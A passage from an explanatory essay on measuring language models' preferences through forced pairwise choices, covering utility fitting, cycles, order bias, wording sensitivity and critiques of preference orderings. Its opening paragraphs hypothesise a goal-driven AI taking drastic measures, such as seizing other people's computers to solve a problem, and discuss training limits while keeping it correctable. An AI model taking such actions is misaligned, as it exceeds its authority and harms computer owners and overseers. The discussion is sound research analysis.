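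Ngo thinks either could happen. People's concepts usually come with a context, and someone who found she had to bring about world peace before she could put a cup on a table would give up on the cup. But although humans evolved in small groups, some now devote their lives to changing the whole world or to what will happen centuries from now. Developers will also have commercial reasons to build systems that plan over years, since a system that runs a company has to do so.

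In the discussion of Ngo's argument, one reader objected that the two mathematical systems could have the same goal and differ only in how many plans they consider. On that view, the woman would order ten coffees if she thought of it and it cost her nothing. We could test this by suggesting that she order ten at no cost. If she still orders only one, the limit is part of what she wants.

A goal could include such a limit by using fixed cut-offs like those in the corridor. If the woman treats every chance of coffee above 90% as equally good, she gains nothing by going from 98% to 99%. But the cut-off limits her only when success is already likely. If every café nearby were closed and her chance fell to 20%, she would favour any plan that raised it back above 90%, however drastic, unless she also cared about what the plan involved.

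A system could in principle learn the limits through training, as the mouse learns to prefer the cheese to the corner. It would need practice in situations where extreme measures work, and a lower reward when it took them. Moving the cheese in a simulated maze is easy, but it is much harder to give a system a realistic opportunity to take over other people's computers to solve a mathematical problem, and to do so safely enough that the system can still be corrected afterwards.

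## Language models asked to choose: value systems inferred from answers

Researchers can ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, without using a maze. They write short descriptions of possible events, show the model two at a time, and tell it to answer "A" or "B". The events can range from a gift to an asteroid strike, so the resulting ranking can cover far more than squares on a grid.

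Current models look consistent by this method. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied it to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Utility functions fitted to some of each model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

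Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found much less consistency when they varied the outcomes themselves. They took 146 statements from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which made this method prominent. For each statement, they chose a property that makes the outcome more or less worth choosing, and used another model to write three weaker and three stronger versions. In an invented example, the statement is that biologists discover a new species, and the property is how useful the species is to medicine.

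If a model prefers the discovery to a kayak, it should also prefer a more useful discovery to the kayak. If it instead prefers the kayak to the more useful discovery, but still ranks that discovery above the original one, its preferences form a cycle.

Ajayi and colleagues kept only the 100 sets of seven versions that a separate model, GPT-5.5, could reliably put in the intended order. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. Each pairing of a set with a comparison statement gives seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. The table shows how often this held. "Reasoning" means the model works through the question before answering.

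| Model, from smallest to largest | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was not the most consistent.

The test is strict, because one small dip is enough to fail. If the six steps between versions were independent, a model that got each step right 86% of the time would pass only about 40% of the time. So these scores are closer to the 94.4% than they look. But the test is lenient towards a model that always answers "A". Each version comes first in half the trials, so every version would win half its comparisons and the model would always pass.

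Maurice got rid of a cycle by describing his outcomes more finely. The models' choices fit a ranking well on the original list of outcomes, but inconsistencies appear when researchers add finer differences to the list.

### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 23 models. They normally asked about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on outcomes whose utilities seemed close or that they had rarely compared. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, because some models' answers depend on which option comes first.

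They then fitted a random-utility model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around a fixed average. With μ for the average, σ for the size of the variation and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the formula is

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a parrot 16 times out of 20. If both utilities have a σ of 1, the kayak's average must be about 1.19 higher than the parrot's, because Φ(1.19 ÷ √2) is 0.8. If both had a σ of 0.5, a gap of 0.6 would be enough. We can't determine from one pair which gap is right, so the researchers fit all the pairs together.

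The fitted utilities also predict the model's choices between pairs it wasn't asked about. If the model chooses the parrot over a coffee mug 80% of the time and every σ is 1, the kayak's utility is 2.38 above the mug's, so the model should choose the kayak over the mug about 95% of the time. The researchers set some pairs aside and checked whether the fitted utilities predicted which outcome the model chose more often.

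### Completeness, cycles and fit

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, did well on this check. The table compares it with a simulated chooser that answered at random.

| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of held-out choices predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome in a pair | 90.3% | 58.7% |

The random chooser scores above 50% in the second row because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. This row measures how decisive a model is, but Mazeika and colleagues treat it as a sign of completeness. An agent can satisfy completeness without being decisive, because it can be indifferent between two outcomes. And a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't show that it is unable to compare the two outcomes.

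Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity by looking for cycles among sets of three outcomes. There are eight ways to choose within the three pairs, and two of them are cycles, so tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. They report that the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. They give GPT-4o's rate as a logarithm, −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the base is 10.

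The higher a model scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the better its choices tended to fit a utility function (correlation 0.76). Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Ajayi and colleagues' results are evidence against this trend continuing in current models. But Mazeika and colleagues' study included models with as few as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so consistency may have risen steeply at first and then levelled off.

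### A vague outcome and its parts

One of Mazeika and colleagues' tests concerns grain directly. The outcome "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" covers victories by several possible candidates. The researchers tested whether a model's utility for this vague outcome matched the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the specific ones. Jeffrey's averaging rule, which the cook used for an omelette with or without company, requires this match.

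Suppose there are three possible winners.

| If a Democrat wins, the winner is | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.2 | −1 |

The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.45. The model passes if its choices give "a Democrat wins" a utility near 0.45.

The researchers ran the same test on lotteries with stated odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Models with higher MMLU scores had a smaller mismatch in both versions, with a correlation of −0.87 for the lotteries and −0.68 for the vague events.

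Passing the test is informative because the two sides of the comparison come from different evidence. The fitted utilities measure the distance between two outcomes by how reliably the model chooses between them, whereas the traveller's lotteries measured the distance between cities by the odds she would accept. These two scales need not agree. If they do, we have some reason to think the fitted utilities measure more than the order of outcomes, and we can describe an event coarsely or finely without changing its value.

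But the test is demanding only when the parts differ substantially in utility. If the model's utilities for the three candidates were 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, any set of probabilities would give an average between 0.40 and 0.50. A model that assigned about the same utility to all Democratic victories would pass even if its answers didn't depend on the candidates' chances.

A failure is also hard to interpret unless we know which probabilities the model is using. A utility of 0.8 for the vague outcome would be wrong with the probabilities in the table, but approximately right if the model assigned Candidate 1 an 80% chance and Candidates 2 and 3 a 10% chance each. Only a utility above 1 or below −1 would break the rule under any probabilities. The model might also fail to account for Candidate 3 until a question mentions that name, as people overlook cancer when they estimate deaths from natural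 causes.

### Hard work and promotion

In another test, Mazeika and colleagues checked whether models value intermediate states for what they lead to. They wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two such states and two possible endings. For example, working hard might give a 70% chance of promotion and taking it easy a 20% chance. If a state matters only for its results, its utility should be the expected utility of its endings. If promotion is worth 1 and no promotion is worth −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and taking it easy 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The researchers found the ending values that best fitted each model's utilities and measured the remaining mismatch, which was smaller for more capable models.

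Mazeika and colleagues then replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that, for example, working hard made promotion less likely. The mismatch became much larger. This shows that the models' utilities don't fit just any set of probabilities, and the researchers take it as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end.

That conclusion depends on what the models were told. If the new probabilities appeared only in the researchers' calculations, the result shows that the models' utilities match how the world usually works. A model could produce this match by valuing hard work for its own sake, since people often praise both hard work and promotion in the texts it learned from. If the models were given the new probabilities, a model that valued hard work only as a means should have valued it less, which would have kept the mismatch small. The large mismatch would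 then count against the conclusion.

A better test would be to tell the model that someone else has already got the promotion, then ask again about working hard. Arghal and colleagues did something similar when they removed the door and left the key. Their model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts.

Failing the test wouldn't prove that a model ignores consequences either. Hard work can be tiring as well as useful, so an agent may give it a value separate from that of its results. The test doesn't allow for this, because it assigns all the value to the final outcomes.

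### When the answer is always "A"

Even large models sometimes choose the same letter when the options are swapped. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model expresses indifference this way when it has to pick a letter. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better.

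*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes a harsher view of such answers, arguing that a model whose choice flips with the order of the options is responding to the form of the question and has expressed no preference. The paper tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. At some time horizons, relabelling the options from a and b to x and y rarely changed the models' choices, but at others several families of models became less stable, and the order of the options also affected their choices.

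The car example fits a third explanation, in which GPT-4o has a weak preference and a stronger bias towards "A". Suppose the car has a utility 0.3 higher than that of $3,000, and being listed first adds 0.5 to either option. The model then answers "A" in both orders, and averaging the two answers gives a tie. A series of small differences could disappear in this way, as the grains of sugar did in the thousand cups of coffee.

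*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the probability the model gives each answer. A model with no preference and no bias should give each label a probability of one half. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when the car comes first and 0.8 when the money does. It is strongly biased towards "A", but it also slightly prefers the car, which is "B" when the money comes first and so has an average probability of (0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.55. If the probability of "A" were 0.85 in both orders, the model would have the same bias but no preference.

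### Wording and the missing "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much other details of a question matter. They gave five models 180 opinion questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, for example putting "not at all important" first instead of "very important", or asked for the answer's number instead of its words. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between people's answers in 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

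The models also judged pairs of job-application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the ratings when the letters differed in long-term or short-term outlook (effect size 0.77), but very little when they differed in attitude to hierarchy (0.015). Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed some of its ratings.

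Newer models are sensitive to wording too. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two versions of a voting problem in which an individual's interests conflict with the group's. The paper describes the versions as logically equivalent, but the models chose option B 4.3% of the time when the wording emphasised the risk to the individual and 68.8% of the time when it emphasised cooperation.

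Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks by rephrasing the questions, translating them into seven languages, adding typing errors and putting long software logs before the questions. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across all these versions.

Both sets of findings can be true, because a correlation depends on how widely the outcomes vary. Suppose rewording a question adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every utility. If the true utilities are spread evenly from −3 to 3, the utilities from two versions of the questions will have a correlation of 0.97. If they are spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.3, the correlation will be only 0.25. So a ranking that includes both a coffee mug and a devastating asteroid can be very stable overall, while the order of similar outcomes changes with the wording.

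The choice of answers offered to a model matters for the best-known result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, two at a time, on two rating scales. On the first scale, each of the four answers favoured one of the two countries, and GPT-4o preferred some countries to others. The second scale added a fifth answer, "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

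Khan and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding may owe more to the form of the question than to deep bias. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the same model may deny such preferences if asked outright. Both groups therefore expect GPT-4o to choose "No preference", but they disagree about whether that answer or the pattern in its forced choices is a better guide to what it would do. If someone says she has no favourite among her colleagues but always gives the best shifts to the same one, the shifts are better evidence of her preference than her statement. A model's forced choice of a country in a questionnaire is not yet evidence of that kind, because the model has only answered a question.

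The ten-to-one ratio may also sound more extreme than the choices behind it. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country in which N lives are worth a × ln(N) + b. If a is the same for both countries, ten American lives equal one Japanese life when b is higher for Japan by 2.3 × a. Suppose every σ is 1. If a is 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 79% of the time. If a is 0.1, it would do so only about 56% of the time, with the same ten-to-one exchange rate. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate from a weak preference.

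### Stated choices and behaviour

All these answers are stated preferences. To see whether they guide what a model does, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to a different kind of question, but the models were still stating preferences rather than acting on them.

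They also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose between pairs of outcomes as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of its open-ended answers with the highest utility fell from 36.6%, measured by its old utilities, to 30.0%, measured by its new ones. The researchers describe this share as mostly preserved.

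*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments with its seven models. The rankings predicted the models' paired choices well, but the preferences failed to work as incentives. The simplest explanation is that the rankings describe only how the models answer a certain kind of question. But developers train models to do their best on every task, and a model already doing its best can't try harder for an outcome it prefers. Researchers could tell these explanations apart with tasks in which a model has to give up one outcome to get another.

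Stated values can also be inconsistent when they are numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studied models that read a person's description of her preferences and then judge offers of an item at a price. It tested whether the average judgments could be explained by a single dollar scale, on which an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price. On such a scale, adding $10 to the price lowers the utility of every offer by the same amount. The judgments failed this test, which matters for programs that use them to make decisions on someone's behalf. However, a person who minds an extra $10 more when she is already spending a lot would also fail, although her preferences could still form an ordering.

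### Are orderings too thin?

Some researchers think that even a perfectly consistent ordering would leave out most of what matters about values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common practice of representing human values as preferences and designing AI systems to satisfy them. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, using concepts such as cowardice or honesty that both describe and evaluate an action. Philosophers call these concepts thick, and concepts such as "better" thin. Maurice's ordering shows that he ranks one way of staying at home below mountaineering, but not that he thinks staying would be cowardly.

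Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the assumption that a person can always weigh her values against one another. The alternatives they propose include partial orderings, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and utilities that are lists or ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. They suggest that the people affected by an AI system negotiate and agree on standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant.

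In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to institutions. If a person puts her career before her relationships, the ordering looks the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to pressure from others. A company that counts clicks may treat compulsive scrolling as a sign that its users want to scroll. Economists have tried to fix this by discarding choices made under the influence of addiction or without full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide which influences disqualify a choice, and that a preference ordering doesn't contain the answer.

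They also argue that orderings leave out the reasons behind them, which people could discuss. One group may rank free speech above the moderation of harmful posts because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks them the other way to protect people's dignity. The disagreement looks like a difference in taste to someone who sees only the two orderings.

Edelman and colleagues are also dissatisfied with values written in ordinary language, as in the documents AI companies use to guide their models, because such texts can be vague and have no fixed structure for reasoning. They propose "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from passing impulses, represent shared norms, and record the reasons that let people apply a value in a new situation. For example, an assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and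 joy more than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

A defender of orderings can answer part of this by describing the outcomes in more detail. Suppose someone values honesty only because it creates trust. We can ask her to rank four outcomes: honesty with trust, honesty without trust, dishonesty with trust, and dishonesty without trust. She will be indifferent between the two outcomes with trust, and between the two without it. Someone who also values honesty for its own sake will rank the honest outcome higher in each pair. The two people's orderings differ, even though neither ordering includes a reason, and we can use them to predict what each person would do if a lie could create trust.

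Edelman and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that it would require too many states to be practical. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million outcomes. Assuming that each feature adds a fixed amount to an outcome's value would leave only 20 numbers to find, but that assumption fails whenever one feature changes the importance of another, as trust does for someone who values honesty only where people rely on her word. Edelman and colleagues also point out that nobody can ask about every pair of outcomes, so researchers need some theory of what people value before they can choose their questions. The same is true of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*.

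The finer ordering also can't separate compulsion from choice unless someone includes that difference in the outcomes. A defender can include it, for instance by asking the person to compare an evening of scrolling with an evening in which the urge to scroll is gone. Her answer is evidence about what she values, but the idea for the question didn't come from her original ordering. Edelman and colleagues are right about this, but the objection applies to inferring values from whatever choices are on record, not to representing values as an ordering once the outcomes are described in enough detail.

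The dispute over incomparable values is narrower than it appears. Partial orderings are still rankings. They give up completeness but can keep transitivity. A system that has to act when two values conflict must choose something, whatever model of value it uses. People can compare its choices across cases and look for inconsistencies, as Ajayi and colleagues did by varying one property at a time. Their test needed both an ordering, to determine which choices would be inconsistent, and a judgement about which property gave the model a reason to choose.
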